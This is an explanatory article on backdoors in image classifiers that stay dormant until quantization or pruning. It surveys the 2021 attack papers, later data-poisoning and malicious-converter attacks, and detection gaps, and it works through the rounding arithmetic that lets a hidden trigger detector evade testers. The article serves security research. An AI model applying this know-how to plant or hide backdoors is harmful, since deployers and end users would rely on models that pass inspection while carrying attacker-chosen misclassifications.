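# Backdoors in image classifiers that activate only after quantization or other compression

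## What is a backdoor that activates only after compression?

A compression-activated backdoor is a fault that an attacker trains into a neural network and that has no effect until someone else compresses the network, usually to fit it on a phone or another small device. Before compression, the network labels images correctly, including those that carry the attacker's secret mark. After compression, it still labels ordinary images correctly but assigns nearly every marked image to a class the attacker chose. Four research groups published such attacks in 2021. All four used quantization, which replaces a network's finely graded numbers with small integers, and one also used pruning, which deletes parts of the network.

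Following these attacks takes a little knowledge of backdoors and rather more of rounding.

### Image classifiers and ordinary backdoors

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A convolutional network computes these probabilities in layers. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers that slide across the layer's input. Each filter produces one output map, called a channel, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. The numbers in the filters are the network's weights, and the values passed from layer to layer are its activations.

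Training sets the classifier's weights. For each batch of labelled images, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get further from the labels. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A trained classifier can have tens of millions of weights, each stored as a 32-bit floating-point number with about seven significant digits. The network in this form is called the full-precision model.

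Backdoors are possible because nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights what it will do on an unusual input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the standard method in *BadNets*. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small pattern (the trigger) to each copy, relabels the copies as a class of the attacker's choosing (the target class), and trains the network on the clean and poisoned images together. The network learns to classify normal images correctly and to output the target class whenever the trigger is present. In one demonstration, a classifier of US traffic signs classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow Post-it note was stuck on them, while its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point.

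Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that only 500 poisoned images were enough for the recipe to work on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

Two percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. A competent attacker keeps it level with the accuracy of a network without a backdoor, because buyers check it. Attack success rate is the share of trigger-marked test images that the network assigns to the target class. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to that class, so a network that ignored the trigger would still score about 10%. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, therefore leave those images out of the count.

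### Turning a weight into an 8-bit integer

Developers quantize networks because low-precision integers need less memory and computation. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights and activations by a factor of 4. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that it also cuts the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The gain in running time is smaller. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, measured speedups of 2 to 3 times on ordinary processors and up to 10 times on some specialised ones.

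The usual method lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the numbers and moves each number to the nearest grid point. For a number $x$, the converter computes an integer $q$, and the approximate original value $\hat{x}$ follows from $q$:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z, \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z)$$

Here $s$ is the scale factor, the size of one integer step in the original units, and $z$ is the zero-point, the integer that represents exactly 0. If $q$ falls outside the 8-bit range, the converter replaces it with the nearest end of that range. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues at Google described this scheme in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), and TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running networks on phones and small devices, adopted it.

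Weights tend to spread roughly evenly around zero, so converters commonly fix their $z$ at 0 and choose only the scale. The simplest choice maps the largest absolute weight to the largest integer. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, write this rule for $b$ bits as $s = \max|w| / (2^{b-1}-1)$. For 8 bits, the scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 127.

Suppose the largest weight in a layer has an absolute value of 0.635. The scale factor is 0.635/127 = 0.005. Take a weight of 0.233 in the same layer:

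1. Divide by the scale: 0.233/0.005 = 46.6.
2. Round to the nearest integer: 47. This is the number that the quantized model stores.
3. Multiply by the scale to get the weight's effective value: 47 × 0.005 = 0.235.

The rounding error is 0.002. It can't exceed half a step, here 0.0025, unless the weight lies beyond the end of the grid. Every weight between 0.2325 and 0.2375 rounds to 47. The attacks exploit the fact that whoever trains the full-precision model can move a weight within that interval without changing the quantized model.

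The scale depends on the largest weight, so one outlier coarsens the grid for the whole layer. If a single weight in the example grew to 1.27, the step would double to 0.01, and 0.233 would become 0.23. The converter could instead keep the finer grid and clip the outlier to the end of the range. Nagel and colleagues describe the choice of scale as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error.

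The number of bits matters far more. With 4 bits, the largest integer is 7, the step grows to about 0.091, and the weight of 0.233 becomes 0.272. The error is about 0.039, roughly twenty times the 8-bit error.

A converter can compute one scale for all the filters in a layer (per-layer quantization, also called per-tensor) or one for each filter (per-channel quantization). The choice matters when some filters have larger weights than others. In the example above, a filter whose largest weight is 0.0635 would use only the integers from −13 to 13 under the shared scale. With its own scale of 0.0005, it would use the full range.

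Real networks can vary this much. A common cause is batch normalization, a rescaling of each channel that converters merge into the weights before rounding. When Krishnamoorthi quantized MobileNet-v1, a compact network for phones, with per-layer scales, its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 70.9% to 0.1%. The best per-channel version scored 70.3%. For ResNet-50, a larger network, the choice of scales made almost no difference (75.0% against 75.1%). Per-channel scales are therefore safer for accuracy, but Nagel and colleagues noted in 2021 that some commercial hardware did not support them.

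The converter can read the range of the weights directly because they are fixed once training ends, but the range of the activations depends on the images that pass through the network. To estimate that range, the converter usually runs a small set of images, called a calibration set, through the full-precision model and records the range of values at each layer. Nagel and colleagues report that this usually requires 500 to 1,000 images, which don't need labels.

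The zero-point is useful for activations, which often have no negative values. If calibration finds values from 0 to 6, the step is 6/255, or about 0.0235, and the converter can set $z$ to −128 so that the whole 8-bit range, −128 to 127, represents values from 0 upwards. An activation of 1.5 then becomes 64 − 128 = −64, which converts back to about 1.506. If the calibration images had produced no value above 4, the grid would end at 4, and the quantized model would treat a later activation of 5 as if it were 4. The calibration set therefore influences the quantized model, and the deployer normally chooses it. Some tools avoid calibration by computing the activation ranges for every input, but Tian and colleagues point out that this can slow the network down a great deal.

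### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization applies these steps to a finished network. It needs no labels or retraining, and in many toolkits it takes a single function call. At 8 bits it usually reduces accuracy very little. With the procedure that Nagel and colleagues recommend, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.68% to 69.60%. A drop that small gives a deployer no reason to suspect that anything else about the network has changed.

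The alternative, quantization-aware training, takes more work. Jacob and colleagues developed it because small networks lost too much accuracy when quantized after training. During each forward pass (the computation that turns an image into a prediction), the training program rounds the weights and activations to the grid, then converts them back to floating-point numbers. The loss therefore reflects the errors the quantized model will make, and the weights can adapt to them.

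Rounding is an obstacle to gradient-based training. Its graph is a staircase. The derivative is zero on each flat part, where a slight change in the input doesn't change the output, and undefined at the edges, where the output jumps. Backpropagation computes the gradient by multiplying the derivatives of successive operations, so a single zero makes the whole product zero, and no weight that feeds into a rounding operation would receive any training signal.

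The straight-through estimator gets round this by pretending. The forward pass uses the true, rounded value. In the backward pass the program replaces the derivative of rounding with 1 for any value inside the grid's range, and with 0 for values beyond its ends:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ lies within the range of the grid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

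In the earlier example, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded weight, 0.235, and uses it to update the underlying weight, 0.233. Suppose each update lowers the underlying weight by 0.0002. The first two updates bring it to 0.2328 and then 0.2326, which both still round to 47. The third brings it to 0.2324, which rounds to 46, so the rounded weight drops from 0.235 to 0.230. The program has to keep the underlying floating-point weight between updates, because a change of 0.0002 would be lost if it stored only the integer.

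The estimator is crude, and researchers have proposed many smoother substitutes. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) proved that a large class of these substitutes trains a network in almost the same way as the straight-through estimator, after adjustments to the learning rate and starting weights. Those adjustments are unnecessary with Adam, a popular training algorithm that sets its own step sizes.

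Quantization-aware training was designed to make the quantized model agree with the full-precision one. But sending gradients through the rounding step can also train the quantized model to give a different answer, and Tian and colleagues adapted this method for their attack. Only the attacker simulates quantization during training, and the victim then applies ordinary post-training quantization.

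Pruning, the other form of compression in this literature, removes weights or whole filters judged unimportant, typically because their values are close to zero. Most hardware cannot take advantage of the gaps left by removing scattered single weights, so practical tools often remove entire filters.

### The four conditions

Write $f$ for the full-precision model and $\hat{f}$ for its compressed version. Let $x$ be a clean image with true label $y$, let $x_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the same image with the trigger added, and let $t$ be the target class. Tian and colleagues define the attacker's goal as four conditions that should hold for every image:

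$$f(x) = y, \qquad \hat{f}(x) = y, \qquad f(x_{\mathrm{tr}}) = y, \qquad \hat{f}(x_{\mathrm{tr}}) = t$$

The first two conditions keep the network useful, so that it passes an accuracy test before and after compression. The fourth is the backdoor itself. The third distinguishes this attack from other backdoors. It requires the full-precision model to give a marked image its correct label, not just to avoid the target class. A network that gave random labels to marked images would fail this condition, and a tester who happened on the trigger would notice. When the condition holds, even a tester who knows the trigger and tries it on the full-precision model sees nothing unusual.

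No real network meets all four conditions on every image, so researchers report a percentage for each. The clean accuracy of both versions and the attack success rate of the compressed one are familiar measures. For the third condition, Tian and colleagues report "triggered accuracy", the share of marked images that the full-precision model still labels correctly.

Ma and colleagues state the same four conditions and call the backdoor in the full-precision model dormant. In 2024 Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, named backdoors that quantization activates quantization-conditioned backdoors. They also expressed the earlier attacks as a common training loss with four terms, one for each condition. They place these backdoors in a wider family whose other members are activated by different routine steps, such as pruning or fine-tuning (further training on a new task).

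An ordinary backdoor differs in a single cell of the table below.

| | Full-precision model, clean image | Full-precision model, triggered image | Quantized model, clean image | Quantized model, triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | correct label | target class | correct label | target class, usually |
| Quantization-conditioned backdoor | correct label | correct label | correct label | target class |

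The claim that an ordinary backdoor usually survives quantization rests on a few experiments. Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary backdoor as the first stage of their attack and found that it remained after quantization. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) tested this more widely in *Qu-ANTI-zation*. They retrained 40 copies of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on data in which they had poisoned a fifth of the samples with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. Quantization changed the attack success rate by 7 to 12%, and by 9.6% on average. This change is noticeable but much smaller than the jump from near 0% to near 100% that a dormant backdoor needs.

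More recently, Pandey and Ye reported that ordinary backdoors kept success rates above 99% after 8-bit conversion and above 90% at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is better evidence because that simulation rounded the weights of both convolutional and fully connected layers. The 8-bit test used PyTorch's dynamic quantization function, which by default converts fully connected layers but leaves convolutional ones in floating point, so much of the network had probably not changed.

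It makes sense that ordinary backdoors survive quantization, which is useful because a network's trained behaviour tolerates small errors in the weights. The response to a trigger is also trained behaviour. Random changes to the weights don't make a network behave very differently after quantization either. Hong and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an AlexNet, with the same mean and spread as the changes made by one of their attacks, and the noisy copies lost at most 13% of their accuracy when quantized. A network has to be trained specifically to behave very differently after quantization.

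### The founding papers

The four papers appeared within a single year, and three of the four groups described their work as a first: Tian and colleagues for using compression to hide a backdoor, Ma and colleagues for attacking TensorFlow Lite, and Pan and colleagues for a backdoor specific to quantization.

- **April 2021.** Tian and colleagues, at Nanjing University and the University of Virginia, described backdoors that either 8-bit quantization or pruning activates, and tested them with PyTorch's own conversion tools.
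- **August 2021.** Ma and colleagues released a preprint and code for a two-stage attack on TensorFlow Lite, which they also carried out against PyTorch Mobile.
- **October 2021.** Hong and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, trained single models to misbehave at several bit widths. Besides backdoors, they showed that quantization could set off a general collapse in accuracy or the misclassification of one chosen image.
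- **ACSAC 2021**, a computer security conference held that December. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, presented an attack named QUASI, with a success rate near 100% after normal quantization. Pan and colleagues also pointed out that a clean full-precision model makes it hard for a victim to trace the attack back to the supplier.

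## How were models expected to reach edge devices, and what did the attacker control?

An attacker has reason to use a dormant backdoor only if someone will inspect the full-precision model after receiving it and someone will then compress it. Without the inspection, an ordinary backdoor would be enough. The 2021 papers assume a supply chain in which both steps happen. Compression was already routine for phones and other small devices, but the assumption that models would be inspected was mostly a prediction.

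### From the trainer to the device

Ma and colleagues give two reasons, delay and privacy, for running networks on edge devices, meaning phones, cameras, watches and other hardware that processes data where it collects it. If a dashboard camera sent each picture to a server to recognise traffic signs, every classification would wait for a round trip over the network, and the driver's data would leave the car.

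The developer may lack the computing power or skill to train a good classifier, and so gets one from somebody else. The developer can either give labelled images to a training service, which returns a trained network, or download a trained network from a public collection such as GitHub or ModelZoo. In both cases the attacker is the supplier. If the developer outsources the training, the attacker also receives the training data.

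The supplier delivers the full-precision model. Ma and colleagues argue that developers prefer this because the right low-precision format depends on the device, and one full-precision model can be converted to several formats. The attack depends on this preference, because if the supplier had already quantized the network, the backdoor would be active when the developer received it.

Next, the developer, or the repository that hosts the model, runs a backdoor detector on the full-precision model and finds nothing. The developer then passes the model and some calibration images to a converter. TensorFlow Lite's converter writes a .tflite file, which holds the integer weights and the scale factors for each layer. This quantization activates the backdoor, but the developer measures the quantized model's accuracy on ordinary images, gets the expected result and ships the file inside the product.

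The attacker still has to find a device that runs the network and show it the trigger. Tian and colleagues leave this stage out of their experiments but suggest that the attacker could track who buys the model, search app stores for products that contain it, or persuade the developers of a particular app to adopt it. Ma and colleagues add that many small devices run unattended outdoors, which makes it easier to present a trigger. Against a face-recognition system, the trigger could be a pair of glasses in a special colour.

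### Why the developer would choose 8 bits

An attacker who doesn't control the conversion has to guess the format, which was easy in 2021, partly because of memory limits. According to Ma and colleagues, a trained network could occupy a few hundred megabytes, while most small connected devices had only a few megabytes of memory.

Edge hardware was also better suited to integers. Many low-power chips cannot do floating-point arithmetic, but microcontrollers (the tiny processors inside appliances and sensors) commonly support 8-bit integer operations. Some specialised accelerators, such as Google's Edge TPU, accept only integer data.

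TensorFlow Lite offered three kinds of post-training quantization. Dynamic range quantization stores the weights as 8-bit integers and works out the activation ranges while the network runs. Float-16 quantization keeps floating-point numbers but halves their length. Full integer quantization converts both weights and activations to integers, which saves the most memory and time. Ma and colleagues assumed that the victim would choose full integer quantization with 8-bit weights. Tian and colleagues also chose 8 bits because it was the fastest format that all the major mobile frameworks supported. Using fewer bits was unattractive to most developers because it almost always reduced accuracy.

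To show how many devices could be affected, Ma and colleagues cite estimates that TensorFlow Lite had reached more than 4 billion mobile devices by 2020 and that the world contained over 250 billion microcontrollers. Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024) gives a lower figure for the toolkit, with more than 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices. The two TensorFlow Lite figures may measure different things. Neither source reports how many of those devices run an image classifier from an outside supplier, which is the relevant number here.

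The microcontroller figure is even less relevant. Ma and colleagues attacked VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and Tian and colleagues report that the well-known networks in these families have tens of millions of weights. Even at 8 bits per weight, such a network needs tens of megabytes, far more than a typical microcontroller has. Phones are a much more plausible target for deployment. Tian and colleagues also attacked MobileNet, which is more compact.

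### The case for inspecting only the full-precision model

Tian and colleagues divide the supply chain among three parties. The malicious trainer fully controls training but has no control over compression, though they have some idea of how others will compress the model. The model tester, who may be the repository's maintainer or an independent testing service, runs the best available backdoor detectors on the submitted model. The tester doesn't know that anyone will compress the model or that compression could hide a backdoor. The deployer trusts the tester's verdict, compresses the model and checks its accuracy, but runs no backdoor tests. The attack succeeds if the model passes the tester's inspection and its backdoor works after the deployer compresses it.

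Ma and colleagues describe a single user who both tests and deploys the model. Because this user could inspect either version, Ma and colleagues give three reasons why the user would inspect only the full-precision one.

Researchers built the existing backdoor detectors for floating-point networks. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, uses gradients to search for the smallest pattern that would push images of every kind into one class. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that force a particular output, so it needs access to the network's activations. Neither gradients nor activations are available from a .tflite file. TensorFlow Lite provided no tool for converting the file back into a form these detectors could use, so the user would have to extract the integer weights, match them to the right architecture, and reproduce the scaling in every layer. A third detector, MNTD, is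 a classifier trained to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones by their output scores. Quantization changes those scores from continuous values to integers between −128 and 127, which can make MNTD less accurate.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a quantized model is hard to run on an ordinary computer. On their test machine, which had a recent Intel processor and a gaming graphics card, the TensorFlow Lite version of a network took about 6 seconds to classify one image. At that speed, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 83 hours. For their own attack, they wrote an emulator that reproduces the integer arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which reduced the time for one training pass to about 2 minutes. But writing an emulator requires detailed knowledge of the converter, and each form of quantization may need its own emulator.

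The remaining reason is that a user who converts one full-precision model into $N$ quantized versions would have to run $N$ inspections instead of one.

These obstacles are real, but they are more serious for some testers than for others. The model is hard to run mainly in TensorFlow Lite on a desktop computer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a microcontroller with integer arithmetic would not have this problem, so a developer could at least test the quantized model on the device itself. Even the desktop version, at 6 seconds per image, could classify 1,000 test images in 100 minutes, which is fast enough to measure accuracy but too slow for a detector that needs many thousands of passes. With PyTorch, a tester could have used the same floating-point simulation of quantization that Tian and colleagues used for their attack.

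How much work testing takes also depends on who does it. A developer who ships one quantized model has to test only that model. Ma and colleagues tried five settings, three in TensorFlow Lite and two in PyTorch Mobile. Covering all five would take a repository's maintainers five times as much work as covering one, and they still couldn't know which calibration images each deployer would use.

In more recent work, Li and colleagues agree that quantized models pass gradients poorly, which rules out most defences that rely on gradients. Pandey and Ye measured how quantization affects the detection of ordinary backdoors. They assumed the opposite order, with the defender quantizing the model first and then inspecting the version to be deployed. They ran five detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The detectors found the backdoor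 in 20% of tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits.

This supports Ma and colleagues only weakly, because there were few detections to lose. With five detectors and two datasets, 20% is two detections in ten. The 4-bit test, which simulated the rounding in floating point, is more informative. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, though not in the CIFAR-10 one. A tester who simulates the rounding can therefore still use at least some existing tools.

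### Did anyone inspect downloaded models at all?

Tian and colleagues assume that the repository tests contributed models with state-of-the-art detectors, though they acknowledge that this was not common practice when they wrote. They expected such testing to become relevant soon because people were releasing more models, developers were becoming more aware of the risks, and research on detection was growing. Their paper is best read as a warning that if repositories start certifying full-precision models as free of backdoors, the certificate will not cover the compressed versions.

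Ma and colleagues assume that the user is unlikely to have computing resources, expertise in deep learning or programming skills, since otherwise the user would have trained a network without outside help. This explains why the user can't take apart a .tflite file, but it also makes it hard to believe that the user runs a backdoor detector on the full-precision model. MNTD, for example, requires its operator to train many clean and backdoored networks before it can test a single suspect network, which is unrealistic for someone who lacks the resources to train even one. Ma and colleagues do, however, describe only what such a user would inspect if the user inspected anything.

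If nobody inspects the full-precision model, the attacker gains much less from keeping the backdoor dormant. Ordinary backdoors are easier to train and, as the experiments in the previous section showed, usually survive 8-bit quantization. The main remaining advantage would be that the attack is hard to trace back to the supplier, as Pan and colleagues pointed out.

Tian and colleagues' division of labour is therefore more convincing: a tester with expertise examines the original model, and a deployer without it relies on the result. Even careful people could assume that quantization, which hardly changes accuracy, hardly changes anything else. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model for security-critical use in the form in which it will run. Researchers who study language models now describe the same gap between the version people verify and the version they deploy (e.g.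 Seo, Park and Park, 2026, *ReQOR*).

### What the founding attacks assumed

None of the 2021 attackers could modify the victim's conversion software, so they had to prepare a network whose backdoor would activate when an honest deployer converted it. The attacks differed in how much the attacker needed to know about that software, as the table shows for those by Tian and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues.

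| Attack | Control of training | Data | Conversion tool | Images used during conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, quantization | Full | Training set | PyTorch's built-in 8-bit converter, with activation ranges fixed in advance | A random sample of the training set, or the deployer's own images, unknown to the attacker |
| Tian and colleagues, pruning | Full | Training set | A known automatic pruning tool and method; the overall amount of pruning known exactly or within a range | Example images released by the trainer, or a random subset of them |
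| Ma and colleagues | Full | Training set | The public TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile converter with default operations, mainly at 8 bits | Not mentioned in the threat model |

Knowing the converter is a modest requirement, because TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch are free to download and an attacker can use them to convert the malicious network and check that the backdoor appears. The calibration images are less predictable, because the deployer chooses them. Tian and colleagues therefore ignored the activations during training, so their attack relies only on what quantization does to the weights, which doesn't depend on the calibration set. They still tested the finished backdoors with both weights and activations quantized, as a deployer would use them.

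The pruning attack requires more of the attacker, who has to predict how much an automatic pruning tool will remove from each layer. Tian and colleagues argue that the overall amount can sometimes be inferred from the hardware. For example, a developer who wants to run a network inside Intel SGX, a protected area of a processor, may have to fit it into 128 megabytes, so the attacker can estimate how much the developer will prune. They also assume that the developer doesn't retrain the network while pruning it. Many pruning tools retrain to restore lost accuracy, but a developer who has only a few example images may have to skip that step.

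Hong and colleagues also assume that the attacker supplies the network, as do Pan and colleagues. Hong's group also tried a variant in which the attacker is one of many participants training a shared network (federated learning). Ma and colleagues object that neither group tested its attack against a commercial framework, only against its own quantization code.

The basic threat model has hardly changed since. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) assumes the attacker has full control over training but none over the deployer's exact settings. The attacker targets common schemes, such as 8-bit or 4-bit conversion with rounding to the nearest value, and cannot adapt after the model is released. The defender has the full-precision model and perhaps a small set of validation images, but neither the original training data nor the trigger.

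### Attacking through the data alone

Full control over training is a strong assumption because it rules out attacks on organisations that train their own classifiers. *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its attacker only adds poisoned images to the training data and knows nothing about the network that the victim will train on them.

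This is much harder than the attacks of 2021, because an attacker who supplies images never sees the weights, whereas one who trains the network can compute what quantization will do to it and adjust the weights accordingly. Huynh and colleagues use a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's unknown network, and a generator, a second network that produces the trigger pattern. They train the two in alternation, so that the generator learns a pattern suited to the purpose instead of using a fixed white square. The victim then unknowingly trains on the poisoned data and quantizes the resulting network, which activates the backdoor.

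Huynh and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and ImageNet10 (ten classes), and against leading backdoor defences. Their threat model includes considerably more possible victims. A company that refuses all outside models but collects its training images from the internet is exposed to this attack, though not to the one Tian and colleagues describe. The trainer is not malicious and may be the same person who quantizes the network.

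### Attacking through the converter

The reverse approach leaves training alone and corrupts the conversion. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QuRA, an attack in which the full-precision model is entirely clean and malicious code in the quantization tool adds the backdoor. The attacker could be a hacker who tampers with an open-source tool, a dishonest company that quantizes networks for clients, or an employee with access to either.

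The code exploits the converter's freedom to round each weight up or down. In the example from the previous section, a weight of 0.233 lies between two grid values, 0.230 and 0.235. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.235, but QuRA's code may pick 0.230 if that makes the network more likely to assign marked images to the target class. It does this for a selected share of the weights in each layer and rounds the others to preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

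The code needs only the unlabeled calibration images that the user supplies anyway. It uses 512 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The code also designs its own trigger for each network. In a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the trigger covers a 6-by-6-pixel square.

The results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the number of bits. Each accuracy cell below shows accuracy after normal quantization, then after quantization with the malicious code.

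| Network | Accuracy at 4 bits | Attack success at 4 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits | Attack success at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.60%, 91.37% | 87.77% | 92.10%, 88.94% | 35.10% |
| VGG-16 | 90.32%, 89.68% | 99.87% | 91.13%, 90.49% | 61.31% |
| Vision transformer | 96.36%, 97.30% | 99.99% | 97.53%, 97.21% | 99.22% |

At 8 bits, the grid is so fine that rounding a weight the wrong way barely changes it, so the attack on the two convolutional networks is much less effective. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 8-bit attack on ResNet-18 still reached a success rate of 95.25%, but the network's accuracy fell from 53.40% to 20.48%, which any user would notice. The vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, was vulnerable at both precisions.

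For convolutional classifiers, QuRA is mainly a threat at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues concede that 8 bits are enough for most uses, but note that developers may have to use fewer on microcontrollers with only hundreds of kilobytes of memory.

Much of the attack's success depends on optimising the trigger. When Chen and colleagues used an unoptimised trigger of the same size, the success rate on the 4-bit ResNet-18 fell from 87.77% to 3.27%. On the vision transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the optimised trigger sent 30.89% of images to the target class even before quantization, so some of the effect comes from an ordinary weakness of the clean network, which rounding amplifies. The attack code computes the trigger from the user's own network, so the attacker also has to obtain a copy of the trigger. This is easy for a dishonest quantization service but harder for a hacker whose code runs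 on someone else's computer.

The attackers in the 2021 papers control training and only predict how the victim will quantize the model. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they present QuRA as less demanding than the earlier attacks, which they say require control over both training and quantization. QuRA does avoid the risk of a wrong prediction, because the attacker's code performs the quantization. But the attacker has to compromise software or a service that the victim trusts, which may be harder than uploading a network to a public repository.

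The two kinds of attack also call for different precautions. QuRA can backdoor a model whose full-precision version is clean, but the user can compare the two versions. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether the differences between the original and quantized weights look like normal rounding. This check would not reveal a dormant backdoor, because the rounding is normal and the backdoor is already in the original weights. Yang and colleagues accordingly exclude compromised tools from the threats their defence is meant to handle.

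### Evidence of real attacks

The experiments above show what an attacker could do to networks that the researchers had trained or adapted themselves. As evidence that someone might try such an attack, Chen and colleagues cite other kinds of incidents. The security company Checkmarx uncovered a supply-chain attack on Python software that affected more than 170,000 users. A 2019 lawsuit alleged that Tencent's cloud service had deliberately degraded a start-up's model. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system.

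None of these cases involved a quantization backdoor. They make it plausible that someone could tamper with a conversion tool or service, and the Python case shows that malicious software can spread widely before anyone notices. They are less relevant to the attack that Tian and colleagues and Ma and colleagues describe, in which a sound tool converts a malicious network. A dormant backdoor would also be hard to recognise in the field, because its victims would see an occasional misclassification while the supplier's original model would pass every test.

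### The two frameworks since 2021

Both toolkits that Ma and colleagues attacked have since changed. Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT, short for Lite Runtime, in September 2024, explaining that the toolkit now also runs networks built in PyTorch, JAX and Keras. The old TensorFlow Lite packages still work, but Google reserves new features and performance improvements for LiteRT. In January 2026, Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) announced in *LiteRT* that the toolkit now fully included the faster hardware acceleration Google had previewed in 2025.

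The vulnerability remains under the new name. Ma and colleagues had reported their attack to the TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that no change to the toolkit's implementation would stop it, because the cause is the general design of post-training quantization. Google says that developers who switch only need to change the package name and can keep their program's logic.

PyTorch no longer actively supports PyTorch Mobile and directs users to ExecuTorch, its newer library for running networks on devices. PyTorch Mobile never left beta, according to the same page, although developers were already using it widely in products. The experiments on it are still good evidence that the attack was not limited to Google's software. They don't show how a particular backdoored network would behave after conversion with ExecuTorch, because that depends on how the converter chooses its scales and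 rounds the weights.

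## How can rounding errors carry a hidden behaviour?

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantization step, and such small changes normally have little effect on a network's predictions. Yet when the attack works, rounding alone raises its success rate from near 0% to near 100%. This is possible because each unit in a network adds up the contributions of many weights. Rounding errors that push the sum in different directions mostly cancel, but many small errors that push it in the same direction add up to a large change.

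### A neuron with 100 weights

The following example uses invented numbers and is an illustration, not a measurement of a real network. Take a single neuron, a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. It has 100 weights, and the grid has a step of 0.1. The attacker has trained 50 of the weights to +0.051 and the other 50 to −0.049. The trigger sets every input to 1, so the neuron's output is simply the sum of its weights:

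$$50 \times 0.051 + 50 \times (-0.049) = 0.1$$

Now round the weights. The value 0.051 is slightly more than half a step, so it becomes 0.1. The value −0.049 is slightly less than half a step below zero, so it becomes 0. The output is now:

$$50 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 0 = 5.0$$

Rounding moves each of the 100 weights up by 0.049, which is within the limit of half a step, and together these changes raise the output by 4.9. If the next layer responds only when this output exceeds 2.5, the trigger has no effect on the full-precision model but activates the backdoor in the quantized one.

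In an ordinary network, the rounding errors don't line up like this. A weight's rounding error is about equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and +0.05, so its standard deviation is $0.1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.029. The sum of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as large, about 0.29. The attacker's shift of 4.9 is about 17 times that.

The neuron must also stay inactive on clean images. Suppose a clean image produces inputs of +1 and −1 at random. Each rounding error is multiplied by its input, so about half of the errors push the output up and half push it down. The typical shift is $0.049 \times \sqrt{100}$, or about 0.49. The output typically has a size of 0.50 before rounding and 0.71 afterwards, and fewer than one clean input in 5,000 would take it past 2.5. Clean accuracy can therefore stay high because the errors, though the same for every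 image, add up only for inputs with the right pattern.

Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so none of a layer's inputs are negative, and rounding every weight up would shift the output for clean images too. The attacker needs upward errors in the weights for inputs that the trigger raises, and errors that balance out across the other inputs. Training on both clean and triggered images can produce this pattern.

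After rounding, the neuron in the example is a trigger detector with 50 weights of 0.1 and 50 of zero. At full precision, the detector is hidden because the weights cancel its effect almost exactly. Ma and colleagues point out that many full-precision values round to the same integer, so a network with an active backdoor and one with a dormant backdoor can become the same quantized model.

### From one neuron to a whole network

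Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, give a general form of this argument. They wanted to protect networks from accidental rounding damage, so they worked out the worst that rounding could do. Let $f$ be any output of the network, $g_i$ the gradient of that output with respect to weight $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the rounding error of that weight. For small errors, the change in the output is approximately

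$$\sum_i g_i \Delta_i, \qquad |\Delta_i| \le \frac{s}{2}$$

where $s$ is the step. The sum is largest when every error has the maximum size and the same sign as its gradient, and it then equals $\frac{s}{2}\sum_i |g_i|$. In the example, the gradient for each weight is just the input it multiplies. The trigger makes all the gradients positive, to match the errors, while a clean image gives them mixed signs.

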